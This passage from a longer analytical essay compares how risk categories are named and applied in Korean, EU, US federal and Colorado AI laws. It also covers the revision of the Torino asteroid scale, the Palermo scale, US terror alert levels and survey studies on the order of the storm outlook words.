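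If Lee Hae-min was right about the industries, the committee did little more than rename the category. The definition still includes the word "risk". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, high-impact AI means systems that are used in one of the areas the law lists and that could greatly affect or "pose a risk to" people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

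### How the Korean category differs from the European one

CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists ten areas of high-impact AI, and the government can add more by decree. The ten include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loans, public services and school assessment. Most of these also appear in the EU's list of high-risk uses or fall under its product safety rules, which supports Lee Hae-min's remark about industries.

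The two laws classify systems differently, however. In the EU, a system's intended purpose normally determines its category. Korea adds a second step, according to a draft guideline from the Ministry of Science and ICT described in Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). A company whose system falls within a listed area must also judge whether the system's effects or risks are significant, based on how essential the rights at stake are and how much the AI increases the danger to them. Classification in Korea therefore depends more on the particular system's risk than it does in the EU, even though Korea removed "risk" from the category's name.

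The duties and penalties also differ. *Korea's New AI Law* (Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano) calls the similarities between the two laws "merely superficial". That description is too strong for the lists of areas but fits much of the rest.

| | EU: "high-risk" | Korea: "high-impact" |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the category | Mostly the intended purpose | A listed area and a significant effect or risk |
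| Assessment by an outside body | Required for some systems | Not required |
| Assessment of effects on basic rights | Required of some organisations that use the system | Encouraged |
| Uses banned outright | Several | None |
| Largest fine for companies under the law | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The ministry narrowed the category further in its final guideline, which covers hiring decisions only if they are fully automated. A program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is "high-risk" in the EU but would probably not be "high-impact" in Korea, as long as the recruiter actually makes the decision. According to Park, the ministry has said that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify. Even those cars are exempt from some or all of the main duties if they comply with the laws for their sector. AI already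 affects many decisions about jobs and loans, so few people who hear "high-impact" would expect the category to be nearly empty.

### Whom the duties protect

Lee Hae-min wanted the law to protect everyone affected by AI, but as the ministry applies it, the law mostly protects users. Park illustrates this odd result with a hiring tool that one company develops, another resells, and an employer uses to assess applicants. EU law requires the developer and the employer to protect the applicants. In Korea, the ministry counts the employer as a user, so the developer and the reseller must protect the employer, and the employer has no high-impact duties towards the applicants.

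The applicants have some protection. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that people affected by an AI system can ask for an explanation of its results where this is feasible. The law also encourages companies to assess the effects on people's basic rights, but doesn't require it. The ministry recommends that companies consider the people affected, though Park finds no basis in the law for some of the ministry's recommendations.

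The celebrity in Lee Hae-min's example might get even less protection. The listed areas don't include voice models, so the celebrity would probably have to rely on other laws and on separate rules about labelling AI-generated content.

Park argues that a court could reject the ministry's reading, because guidelines do not bind judges. Park also has a stake in the matter, having helped draft proposals for changing the law, and belongs to the presidential council on AI strategy. That council has now told the ministry to amend the law so that it protects the "affected person" instead of the "user". The amendment would advance Lee Hae-min's aim far more than the new category name has.

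### Objections to "high-impact"

Bizhankook reports that the lawyer Koo Tae-eon objected to the term "high-impact" because an impact can be good or bad and because the term was unfamiliar in Korean law. A program that finds cancers early has a high impact in the ordinary sense because it helps people. The draft guideline keeps some of this ambiguity. It tells companies to consider a system's positive effects, presumably as a reason to leave the system out of the category, although in everyday speech large benefits would be a reason to call it high-impact.

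But the wider meaning also helps a hospital explain why the cancer program needs careful supervision. The hospital can call it "high-impact" because a failure could badly harm patients, even if failures are rare, without suggesting that the program is likely to go wrong.

Companies complained that the category was vague. By March 2025, 65 experts had formed a committee to study amendments, according to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*, and a ministry official named "high-impact" as one of the terms that needed a clear definition. In January 2026, Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act to Take Effect in 2 Days* reported that industry still found the scope ambiguous.

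The new name probably didn't cause this. In 2021, when the draft law still said "high-risk", an association representing Microsoft and other software companies had already asked the Korean government to define that term more clearly. Companies need to know what counts as "significant", and they can't learn that from either name.

Civil society groups had a different complaint. They wanted the law to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does. Lee Hae-min replied that "you cannot regulate imagination" and that lawmakers could write more specific laws later. This is a weak argument against some of the EU's bans, such as the one on inferring employees' emotions at work, because a company could already sell a product that does this. The EU has a prohibited category above "high-risk", but Korea has nothing above "high-impact", so a foreign reader who treats the two terms as equivalent may assume that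 Korea has banned the worst uses.

### "High-impact" and "high-performance"

The Korean law has separate safety duties for very large AI systems, which English-language accounts often call "high-performance". The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) uses "high-impact" in three of the law's official article headings and "high-performance" in none. The safety duties apply to a system if its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, it uses the most advanced technology, and its risks could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The developer must identify and reduce those risks and monitor the system for accidents.

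A system can belong in both categories. If a power company let a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations run its electricity supply automatically, the model could be high-performance and its use high-impact, and each category would bring its own duties. But "high-performance" sounds like praise, as it would for a car, and does not suggest a need for precautions.

The name also suggests speed. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second. The draft decree instead sets the threshold by the total computation used in training, as the legal publisher Chambers explains. These measures are very different, because a slow computer can reach a total of 10²⁶ operations if it runs for long enough, and a fast one can be used to train a small model that stays below it.

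The EU's comparable category, "systemic risk", starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would normally be labeled as having "systemic risk" in Europe but would have no special label in Korea. Park wrote in 2026 that no Korean model had reached the Korean threshold and that only a few American ones likely had. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues for removing the threshold because computation does not reliably predict risk.

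### Writers who still say "high-risk"

English-language writers have only partly adopted Korea's new term, "high-impact". Soon after Korea enacted the law in January 2025, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues titled a section "'High-impact' vs 'high-risk'", then wrote that Korea does not require outside assessment of "high-risk systems". In July 2026, Seungmin Helen Lee wrote that a system could be "both high-performance and high-risk" while explaining the rules for high-impact systems. DLA Piper's guide to Korea, which includes changes made on 20 July 2026, has the heading "High-risk AI in South Korea" above text that says "high-impact".

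Other sources use the terms more consistently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) keeps "high-impact" for Korea and "high-risk" for the EU. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* (2025), a US government page for exporters, also uses "high impact".

All the writers who used "high-risk" also used the official term on the same page, so they knew it. DLA Piper may just use the same headings for every country. Among people who compare laws, "high-risk" seems to have become the general word for any AI that needs extra safeguards, whatever lawmakers call it. Foreign customers could therefore call a Korean company's product "high-risk" even though Korea deliberately avoided the word. These few examples can't show which term Koreans themselves use.

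### Two American categories become one

In the United States, "high-impact" replaced two names, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting." Both appeared in M-24-10, a 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies. The memo's text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, requires minimum safeguards for AI in either category. "Rights-impacting" covered systems that agencies relied on for decisions about matters such as civil rights, housing or credit, and "safety-impacting" covered systems that could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure.

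On 3 April 2025, under a new president, OMB issued a replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It has a single "high-impact" category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" (quoted in Mondaq). According to Federal Budget IQ, the category covers areas including civil rights, access to housing and jobs, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. These are largely the subjects of the two old categories combined.

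Agencies' duties changed more than the subjects the memos cover. Langevin (2026) compares the memos in *Who Governs Government AI?* and finds that agencies must still test systems, assess their impact, arrange an independent review and provide human oversight. For rights-impacting AI, the old memo also required agencies to look for unfair effects and reduce them, monitor discrimination, notify the people affected and let them opt out. The new memo instead calls for agencies to document possible effects on civil rights and offer appeals. It also exempts some small pilot projects from the full requirements.

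OMB could have merged the categories and still kept the extra duties for high-impact systems that affect people's rights. But the merger also removed useful information, because the old names indicated what kind of harm to look for. Langevin describes a Department of Veterans Affairs program that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. It uses health records and takes race into account. "Rights-impacting" would have pointed to possible discrimination and "safety-impacting" to the danger of missing someone who needed help, whereas "high-impact" indicates only that the program matters.

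Some commentators misdescribed the old scheme. ML Strategies (2025) called it a "multi-tiered" classification of risk levels, although rights and safety were two unranked kinds of concern. IAPP, a trade association for privacy professionals, reported that "high-risk AI" had become "high impact uses", although neither old category was called "high-risk". Langevin also writes "high-risk AI" in places, but points out that the change of category was "not merely semantic".

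### Colorado drops "high-risk"

Colorado's AI law of May 2024, the first comprehensive one passed by a US state, called the systems it regulated "high-risk". According to Alston & Bird, the term meant AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" in areas such as education, jobs, health care and housing. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and Colorado never enforced the duties that the first law attached to "high-risk" systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law covers "automated decision making technology" that materially influences consequential decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI delays it.

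The lawmakers' reported reasons concerned the burden on companies more than the vocabulary. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions mounting fears of overregulation, and the sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the first law had been "pretty aggressive". Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the replacement drops the requirements to run risk programmes, carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead notify consumers and give them information after an adverse decision. These changes give companies good reasons, apart from the law's name, to find it less alarming.

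Lawyers disagree about whether the new law covers more or less than the old one. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the old law, which covered all "high risk" systems, with the new one, which applies only to technology used for consequential decisions. But "high-risk" already meant AI used for consequential decisions, so the two laws differ less on this point than the old name suggests. Lowenstein Sandler thinks the new term broadens the law, because it includes any technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings or other information that helps someone make a decision about a person. Alston & Bird add that small businesses using such tools no longer have an exemption. The new law may well cover more companies but place fewer requirements on each.

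"Automated decision-making technology" describes what a system does without implying danger. It sounds as though no person is involved, but the definition also includes tools that only "guide, or assist" a human decision. An employer who read only the name might conclude that a program for ranking applicants was outside the law because a recruiter chose whom to hire.

| Where an employer uses the ranking program | Category name | Does the program belong? |
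|---|---|---|
| European Union | High-risk | Yes |
| South Korea | High-impact | Probably not, if the recruiter really decides |
| A US federal agency | High-impact | Probably, if the ranking is a principal basis for the decision |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Automated decision-making technology | Probably, and duties apply if the ranking materially influences the decision |

Korea and the US government both use the name "high-impact" but would probably classify this program differently. A company that learned in Korea that its program was not "high-impact" could repeat this to an American agency in good faith and be wrong.

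## The Torino scale: new words for the same asteroid calculations

Korea and the US government changed their rules along with their category names, so it is hard to tell what effect the names alone had. Astronomers came much closer to changing only the words when they revised the Torino scale, which they use to tell the public about asteroids and comets that might hit Earth. In the new version, announced in April 2005, they rewrote the descriptions of the levels but kept the numbers, colours and calculations.

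### How an asteroid gets its number

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, created the Torino scale, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 after a meeting in Turin (Torino in Italian). It runs from 0, for virtually no chance of a collision, to 10, for a certain collision that could threaten civilisation. An object's level depends on the probability that it will hit the Earth and the energy it would release, in megatons of TNT.

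The levels do not rise in even steps. An asteroid that would release about 8 megatons could cause what NASA calls "localized destruction", and its possible levels are these:

| Chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.05% | 0 |
| About 0.05% to below 1% | 1 |
| 1% to below 99% | 3 |
| 99% or more | 8 |

Such an asteroid can never be rated 2, and it stays at 3 whether the chance of impact is 1% or 90%. The levels it skips are for larger objects. A 1% chance of regional devastation, for example, is level 4.

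In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) criticised the Torino scale's whole-number levels for hiding some differences and exaggerating others. The names on the invented scale for AI models do the same. The Torino number also doesn't depend on how soon the impact would happen, so an impact in 90 days gets the same number as one in 90 years. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, the scale's founding paper, had recommended always reporting the date with the number.

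Any object that would release less than one megaton is a 0 on the Torino scale, however likely it is to hit. Borzych (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, a review for NASA, that the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 released about half a megaton, damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people. Even if astronomers had seen it coming and been certain it would hit, it would still have been a 0, the category now headed "No Hazard".

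### Monitoring and concern, but by whom?

MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* quotes Binzel saying the calculations behind the revised levels were "still exactly the same". The old headings below come from Infoplease's *A Richter Scale for Close Encounter Asteroids*, and the new ones come from NASA.

| Level | Heading in 1999 | Revised heading | Revised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
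| 0 | Events having no practical consequences | No hazard | None |
| 1 | Events meriting careful monitoring | Normal | No cause for public attention or concern |
| 2 | Events meriting concern | Meriting attention by astronomers | No cause for public attention or concern |
| 3 and 4 | Events meriting concern | Meriting attention by astronomers | Public attention merited if the encounter is less than a decade away |
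| 5 to 7 | Threatening events | Threatening | Governments may need contingency plans, depending on the level and the date |
| 8 to 10 | Certain collisions | Certain collisions | None |

The old headings did not specify who should do the monitoring or feel the concern, and the public did not know that monitoring was routine for astronomers. In *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005), Binzel said that astronomers took "careful monitoring" to mean that they should keep tracking an object with a small chance of hitting the Earth, while the public took it to mean that scientists were worried and were trying to find out whether everyone was going to die.

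The revision changed more than the names. Levels 3 and 4 now came with advice that depended on the date of the encounter, although the date still did not affect the number. The new text also stressed that further observations would probably lower an object's rating to 0. Binzel had followed complaints that the US terror alert colours did not tell people what to do, and he wanted to avoid the same fault. If people became calmer after 2005, the cause might be the extra information rather than the milder headings.

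The new reassurance can also be wrong. According to the description of level 3, new observations will "most likely" lead to level 0, which is sensible when the chance of impact is 2%. But an 8-megaton asteroid with a 90% chance of hitting the Earth would have the same description.

### The false alarms before 2005

The phrase "meriting concern" can't have caused public alarm in the years before the revision, although the Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* blamed it for some of that alarm. According to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2025*, only three asteroids have ever risen above level 1, and the first did so in December 2004, after the new wording had appeared in a book. The earlier scares must have involved asteroids at level 1 or 0. Plus' *Near miss or normal*, written before the revision, had to explain that objects that "merit careful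 monitoring" were of real interest only to astronomers.

The best-known scare began in July 2002, when a reporter found NASA's calculations for the asteroid 2002 NT7, which had a tiny chance of hitting the Earth on 1 February 2019. The story spread widely, and within days a few more observations ruled out the collision. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object programme, told Adler (*Impact risk scale revised*, 2005) that such episodes damaged NASA's credibility because the public saw it predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

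But better wording on the Torino scale might not have prevented the NT7 scare. In *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, Mulligan and Chapman explain that the asteroid was near the boundary between Torino levels 0 and 1, a rating that gave no cause for concern. Some news outlets instead emphasised that it was the first object with a positive value on the Palermo scale, a technical scale that was only a year old. Mulligan and Chapman compare this to calling a plane crash the worst transport disaster of the century when the century has barely begun.

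### Critics of a single number

Some astronomers thought no rewording would be enough. In Britt's *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, the researcher Benny Peiser argues that the public most needs to know how reliable the observations are, and that neither the Torino scale nor the Palermo scale conveys this. A 2% chance of impact based on three nights of observations is much more likely to change than one based on three months.

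Brian Marsden, of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, proposed dividing the time astronomers had tracked an object by the time left until its first possible impact. He called the result the Purgatorio Ratio and thought anything below 0.01 was of "no conceivable interest". For 2024 YR4, an asteroid that might have hit the Earth in December 2032, the ratio rose above 0.01 on about 23 January 2025, four days before the asteroid reached Torino level 3. Marsden's rule would have kept the asteroid out of the news in the early weeks, but would not have prevented the heaviest coverage, which came later.

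Other critics wanted a scale with two or three dimensions that showed probability, energy and perhaps time separately. Mulligan and Chapman replied that no other hazard scale is presented to the public that way, and that even educated people rarely understand two-dimensional graphs. They preferred to keep one simple scale and use it consistently, as seismologists do with earthquake magnitudes despite their private disagreements.

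### The Palermo scale

Specialists need to rank hundreds of objects, nearly all of them at Torino level 0. Chesley and colleagues designed the Palermo scale for this purpose and did not intend it for the public. They compare the chance of a particular impact with the background chance, which is the chance that any object will cause an equal or larger impact over the same period. The archived NASA page *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* gives the formula:

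Palermo value = log₁₀ [ P ÷ (f × T) ], where f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, E is its energy in megatons, and f is the yearly background chance. A value of 0 means the impact is as likely as the background, −2 means it is 1% as likely, and +2 means it is 100 times as likely.

The calculation for 2024 YR4 on 18 February 2025, when NASA's estimate of its chance of impact peaked at 3.1%, goes as follows.

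1. NASA then put the asteroid's diameter at about 55 metres. A sphere of that size with the standard density of 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre has a mass of about 226,000 tonnes. At NASA's estimated impact speed of 17 kilometres per second, it would release about 7.8 megatons.
2. The yearly background chance is f = 0.03 × 7.8^(−4/5), or about 0.0058.
3. The possible impact was 7.84 years away, so the background chance over the whole period was 0.0058 × 7.84, or about 4.5%.
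4. Dividing 3.1% by 4.5% gives about 0.68, and the base-10 logarithm of 0.68 is −0.17.

NASA's published value was −0.18, and the small difference comes from rounding. Even at its peak, 2024 YR4 was only about two-thirds as likely to hit the Earth as some other object at least as powerful was by the same date.

That reassuring comparison depends heavily on the background rate, which Chesley and colleagues based on a 1994 estimate. Their formula implies an impact of this size or larger about every 170 years. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a presentation by one of the NASA specialists who calculated the asteroid's orbit, puts the average interval for this size at about 5,000 years. With that figure, the background chance would be only 0.16%, 2024 YR4 would have been about 20 times as likely as the background, and its Palermo value would have been about +1.3. Using the same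 formula for every asteroid keeps the values comparable, but a precise number can mislead readers as easily as a word can if they don't know how it was calculated.

The two scales can also put asteroids in a different order.

| Asteroid | Year of possible impact | Highest Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | 2029 | 4 | +1.07 |
| 2002 NT7 | 2019 | 1 | +0.18 |
| 2024 YR4 | 2032 | 3 | −0.18 |
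| 2004 VD17 | 2102 | 2 | −0.23 |

2024 YR4 is two levels above 2002 NT7 on the Torino scale but below it on the Palermo scale, mostly because 2024 YR4 is smaller. The Palermo page describes values between −2 and 0 as meriting "careful monitoring" and positive values as meriting "some level of concern". Astronomers had removed almost the same phrases from the Torino scale, but the phrases cause less trouble on a scale for specialists, who know that the monitoring is their job.

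### Apophis and 2024 YR4 in the news

In December 2004, Apophis, then called 2004 MN4, reached level 4, the highest level any asteroid has had. Its chance of hitting the Earth peaked at 2.7%. Britt reports that far fewer people heard about it than might have, because it happened largely over Christmas. Older observations soon showed that the asteroid would miss the Earth in 2029.

2024 YR4 became the first asteroid at level 3 on 27 January 2025, when its impact probability passed 1%. A few days earlier, three centres that calculate impact risks had put the probability at 0.5%, 0.89% and 0.99%. They compared their methods and agreed to accept small differences but to cross 1% at the same time. This avoided the confusion of one agency rating the asteroid 1 while another rated it 3. A small rise in probability was enough to change the advice from no cause for public attention to attention merited.

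The estimate then kept rising, as specialists had expected. At first, astronomers know only a long region of space where an asteroid might be on the date of a possible impact. As they narrow that region, the Earth fills a larger share of it, so the probability of impact rises until the Earth falls outside the region or the asteroid proves to be on course to hit. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records the probability falling from 3.1% on 18 February to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and finally to 0.004%.

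Borzych counts more than 75 news reports over about four weeks and judges that most coverage was factual. He was reviewing NASA's publicity for NASA, but he does record failures, including a newspaper that redrew a map of possible impact sites to include more countries. The scale also caused some confusion. FOX Weather's *Earth in the clear from Asteroid 2024 YR4 strike in 2032* called the asteroid a "3-out-of-10 threat", which sounds like a 30% chance or nearly a third of the way to disaster. FOX Weather's *Why chances of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth just dropped by half* said it had jumped to the "highest asteroid threat" on the scale. No other asteroid was rated that high at the time, but a reader could easily conclude that 3 was the top level. Both reports also made clear that the asteroid was very likely, or effectively certain, to miss.

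Some headlines used a name that isn't on the scale. *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* still used "city-killer" while announcing that the danger was over. Astronomers can choose the official wording for each level, but they can't stop journalists from adding more vivid terms.

Comparing Apophis with 2024 YR4 is a poor test of the old words against the new ones. The new wording was already in print when Apophis reached level 4, even if few journalists had seen it. Apophis was also much larger, its possible impact was more than 24 years away, and it stayed at level 4 for days rather than weeks. In 2025 the space agencies coordinated their messages, and when 2024 YR4's impact probability passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning outside an exercise, which would have made news whatever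 the level was called.

Less coverage in 2025 would not have been a sign of success either. Under the revised advice, 2024 YR4 deserved public attention, unlike Apophis, because its possible impact was less than a decade away. Success depends on whether people who heard about 2024 YR4 understood that it would probably miss, which a count of news reports can't measure.

Binzel and his colleagues consulted astronomers around the world for nearly a year before publishing the new wording, but the evidence that the old wording frightened people is mainly astronomers' impressions and press reports. A randomised comparison of "meriting concern" with "meriting attention by astronomers", using the same facts about 2024 YR4, would be much better evidence.

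## Ordered warning words: US terror alerts and storm outlooks

The US colour-coded terror alert, whose faults Binzel wanted to keep out of the asteroid scale, hardly ever changed level, and new wording alone could not have fixed that. The risk level in American severe storm forecasts changes from day to day, but most people put the words for the levels in the wrong order.

### How "Elevated" became normal

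The US government set up the Homeland Security Advisory System in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had five levels: Low (green), Guarded (blue), Elevated (yellow), High (orange) and Severe (red). Officials announced the level to the public and to the police and other agencies, which were supposed to adjust their precautions to match.

For the country as a whole, officials only ever used two of the five warning words, Elevated and High. The national level never fell to Low or Guarded. *National Terrorism Threat Level* (Zuckerman, 2012) counts 17 changes over the life of the system, only one of them to Severe. That change came in 2006, when British officials foiled a plot to blow up airliners flying from London to North America, and it applied to those flights, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*.

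After 2006 the level did not change. On 2 November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page still listed the nation at Elevated and all flights at High. Even the department's advisers were unsure of the level. At a meeting in September 2009, one believed that New York and Washington had been permanently at orange (High) since 2001, and the chairman replied that he thought most of the country was still at yellow (Elevated).

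"Elevated" implies a comparison with something lower. If the level is Elevated every day for years, people must either believe that the danger is permanently unusual or stop taking the word literally. Zuckerman thinks they stopped taking it literally and came to see yellow and orange as meaning much the same. She offers no survey evidence, but that would have been a reasonable response to a warning that almost never changed.

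Officials also had good reasons to leave the level alone. In September 2009, federal agents arrested Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver whom they suspected of planning to build bombs, and the level stayed at yellow. James Carafano, a security researcher, told The Christian Science Monitor that this was correct because moving to orange was a "blunt instrument" that triggered specific actions. The department would have recommended that federal agencies restrict access to buildings and perhaps cancel events, and nobody yet knew enough about the plot to justify that. Advisories to local police were enough. Staying at yellow was a sensible decision about precautions, but anyone who took the colour as a measure of the danger would have concluded that nothing had happened.

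### The 2009 task force

Carafano also belonged to a task force that the department had asked to review the system that summer. It concluded that the public was at best indifferent to the alerts, and that at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence in the system".

The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) reports the task force's finding that the alerts had worked reasonably well for police, firefighters and other institutions but poorly for the general public. The institutions were in constant contact with the department and knew what it expected of them at each level, while the public had only the colour and the word.

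The task force's members split evenly over whether to keep colours or any other graded scale, but all agreed that such a scale, if the department kept one, needed substantial reform. *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April* (Thomas and Ryan, 2011) quotes a line from the task force's report that the colour code "should be abandoned". The article also mentions the split, so the line can only have expressed the view of some members, although it sounds like the verdict of the whole group.

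The task force proposed cutting the levels from five to three and making Guarded the normal level. After any increase, the level would come down within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it there. The task force also wanted officials to alert only the regions or industries under threat, explain the threat and what people should do about it, and report back to the public afterwards. It asked for written criteria and for dedicated staff, because the system had never had its own staff for managing an alert in a crisis, according to an extract of the task force's report published by Security Debrief.

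Making Guarded the baseline would have been partly a relabelling, since the threat itself would not have changed. "Guarded" would have come to mean normal, as "Elevated" had. That would have done no harm, because some level has to be normal and officials would still have had words for anything worse. OpenAI deleted its own unused lower levels.

The 15-day limit was probably the more important idea. An official who lowers an alert will look careless if an attack follows, and nobody gets blamed for leaving it up, so alerts tend to stay. Under the proposal, the level would fall after 15 days unless someone justified keeping it high. Anthropic's precautionary rule for AI models instead required justification for choosing the lower category.

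### Two alerts with an end date

In 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had only two kinds of alert. An "Elevated Threat Alert" warned of a credible threat against the United States, and an "Imminent Threat Alert" warned of one that was also specific and impending. According to Zuckerman, each alert would include a summary of the threat, the areas affected, steps the public could take and an expiry date.

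Under the new system, there was no alert on a normal day, so no alert word would come to mean "normal" as long as officials let alerts expire. The department kept the word "Elevated" but changed its meaning. Under the colours, it had been the lowest level the country ever reached. Now it meant that officials knew of a credible threat, and people who remembered it as the yellow level might not have found it alarming.

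By September 2012, more than a year later, the department had issued no alerts, even after the killing of Osama bin Laden in May 2011. Zuckerman considers this a strength of the system, and it does show that officials had stopped using alerts for general unease. But a system that issues no alerts does little to show the public when the risk is higher. In the week Zuckerman wrote about, the authorities were warning religious organisations of possible violence, yet the department issued no public alert. In December 2015 the department added a third kind of notice, the Bulletin, for general trends and developments that didn't amount to a specific threat.

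Officials had told Thomas and Ryan that the replacement would resemble Britain's alerts. Britain used five words, without colours, and defined each by how likely an attack was. In January 2011 the level was "severe", which meant that an attack was highly likely. "Severe" had been the top of the American scale, but Britain had "critical" above it, for an attack expected imminently. An American in London would have had to look up the scale to learn that "severe" was not the highest level.

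### Where "Enhanced" came from

Nobody seems to have tested whether Americans could put the terror alert words in order, but researchers have run several such tests with the storm outlook words, and people did poorly.

The Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, publishes maps of where severe thunderstorms are likely over the next few days. A thunderstorm is severe if it produces a tornado, hail more than an inch across or gusts above 58 miles per hour. The centre assigns each area one of five risk categories, based mainly on the probability of such an event within 25 miles of a given point. From lowest to highest, the categories are Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate and High.

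"Enhanced" sounds higher than "Moderate" but ranks below it because of how the centre built the scale. Until 2014 the scale had three named categories, Slight, Moderate and High. Slight covered several different probabilities, and emergency managers, the local officials who prepare for disasters, wanted to see the differences on the main map. But they insisted that Moderate and High stay the same, because they used those categories to trigger their own operations. So the centre added Marginal at the bottom and split off the upper part of Slight as "Enhanced Slight", a name that showed where the category belonged. Technical constraints then forced the centre to shorten the name to "Enhanced", according to Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues in *Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation Using Categorical and Numeric*.

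The centre had a good reason to want more categories. Bill Bunting, one of its managers, told the Hutch Post (2021) that many people had looked only at the words and ignored the probabilities. With five categories, almost any change in the probabilities would change the word. But a new word helps only if people know whether it means more risk or less. The centre had asked users about the new names in a survey on its website, but the survey did not settle whether users understood the names. The centre's leaders expected some controversy.

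### Putting the words in order

Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues, in *Colorful Language*, gave the five words to 3,006 American adults in a 2019 survey and asked them to rank the words from lowest risk to highest. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and race. Participants saw no map, and the words started in a random order. These were the four most common answers:

| Order, from lowest risk to highest | Share of participants |
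|---|---|
| Slight, Marginal, Moderate, Enhanced, High | 16.8% |
| Marginal, Slight, Moderate, Enhanced, High | 12.3% |
| Slight, Marginal, Enhanced, Moderate, High | 7.5% |
| Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate, High (the official order) | 6.8% |

Five words can go in 120 orders, so random guessing would produce the official one less than 1% of the time. Participants had some knowledge of the order, since more than 60% put High at the top and the most common mistakes were swapping Marginal with Slight and Enhanced with Moderate. The eight most common orders account for 59% of participants, and about 70% of that group ranked Enhanced above Moderate.

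Alper (2021) describes another survey, in which Forbes asked nearly 4,000 people to rank the words and found that they got four of the five wrong. Swapping two pairs of neighbouring words is enough to misplace four, so the result need not mean total confusion. The Enhanced–Moderate swap matters more, because Moderate is the second-highest category and the highest that many places ever see. Someone who takes it for a middling risk could ignore the most dangerous forecast their town will get.

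Experience didn't seem to help. People who lived in the parts of the country with the most tornadoes, or who followed the weather closely, ranked the words no better than others did. Skill with numbers did help, but Ernst and colleagues estimate that even a person with the highest score on their numeracy test had only a 16% chance of giving the official order, compared with 6% for a person with the lowest score.

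Participants did somewhat better with the colours. About 12% gave the official order of green, yellow, orange, red and magenta. The most common answer, from about 16%, swapped red and magenta, and at least 40% put red at the top. Most people associate red with the worst danger, so a scale that puts another colour above it will mislead some of them.

The survey probably exaggerates the confusion a little. It had no "don't know" option, and anyone who skipped the question left the words in their random starting order, which the researchers could not distinguish from a real answer. On the real map, the colours also form rings around the area of greatest risk, which makes their order easier to see. But people often hear the words without seeing the map, and random answers can't explain why so many participants made the same two swaps.

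### One forecast at a time

In real life, people hear one forecast and decide how worried to be, without having to rank five words. Krocak and colleagues tested this the following year with another 3,000 American adults. They asked each person to imagine that, at eight on a Saturday morning, they received a tornado forecast for that evening. The forecast used one of 15 phrases, such as "a slight risk", "a level 2 of 5 risk" or "a 5% chance". Participants rated how concerned they would be, from 0 to 100, and how likely they would be to change their plans. The study covered only the three middle categories, where earlier research had found the most confusion.

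| What the forecast contained | Slight (level 2, 5%) | Enhanced (level 3, 15%) | Moderate (level 4, 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 50 | About 65 | 50 |
| Level only | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Percentage only | 20 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Word and level | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Word and percentage | 20 | 50 | 45 |

The figures are median ratings of concern. People were no more worried by a Moderate risk than by a Slight one when they saw only the word, but their concern rose at each step, as it should, when they saw only the level.

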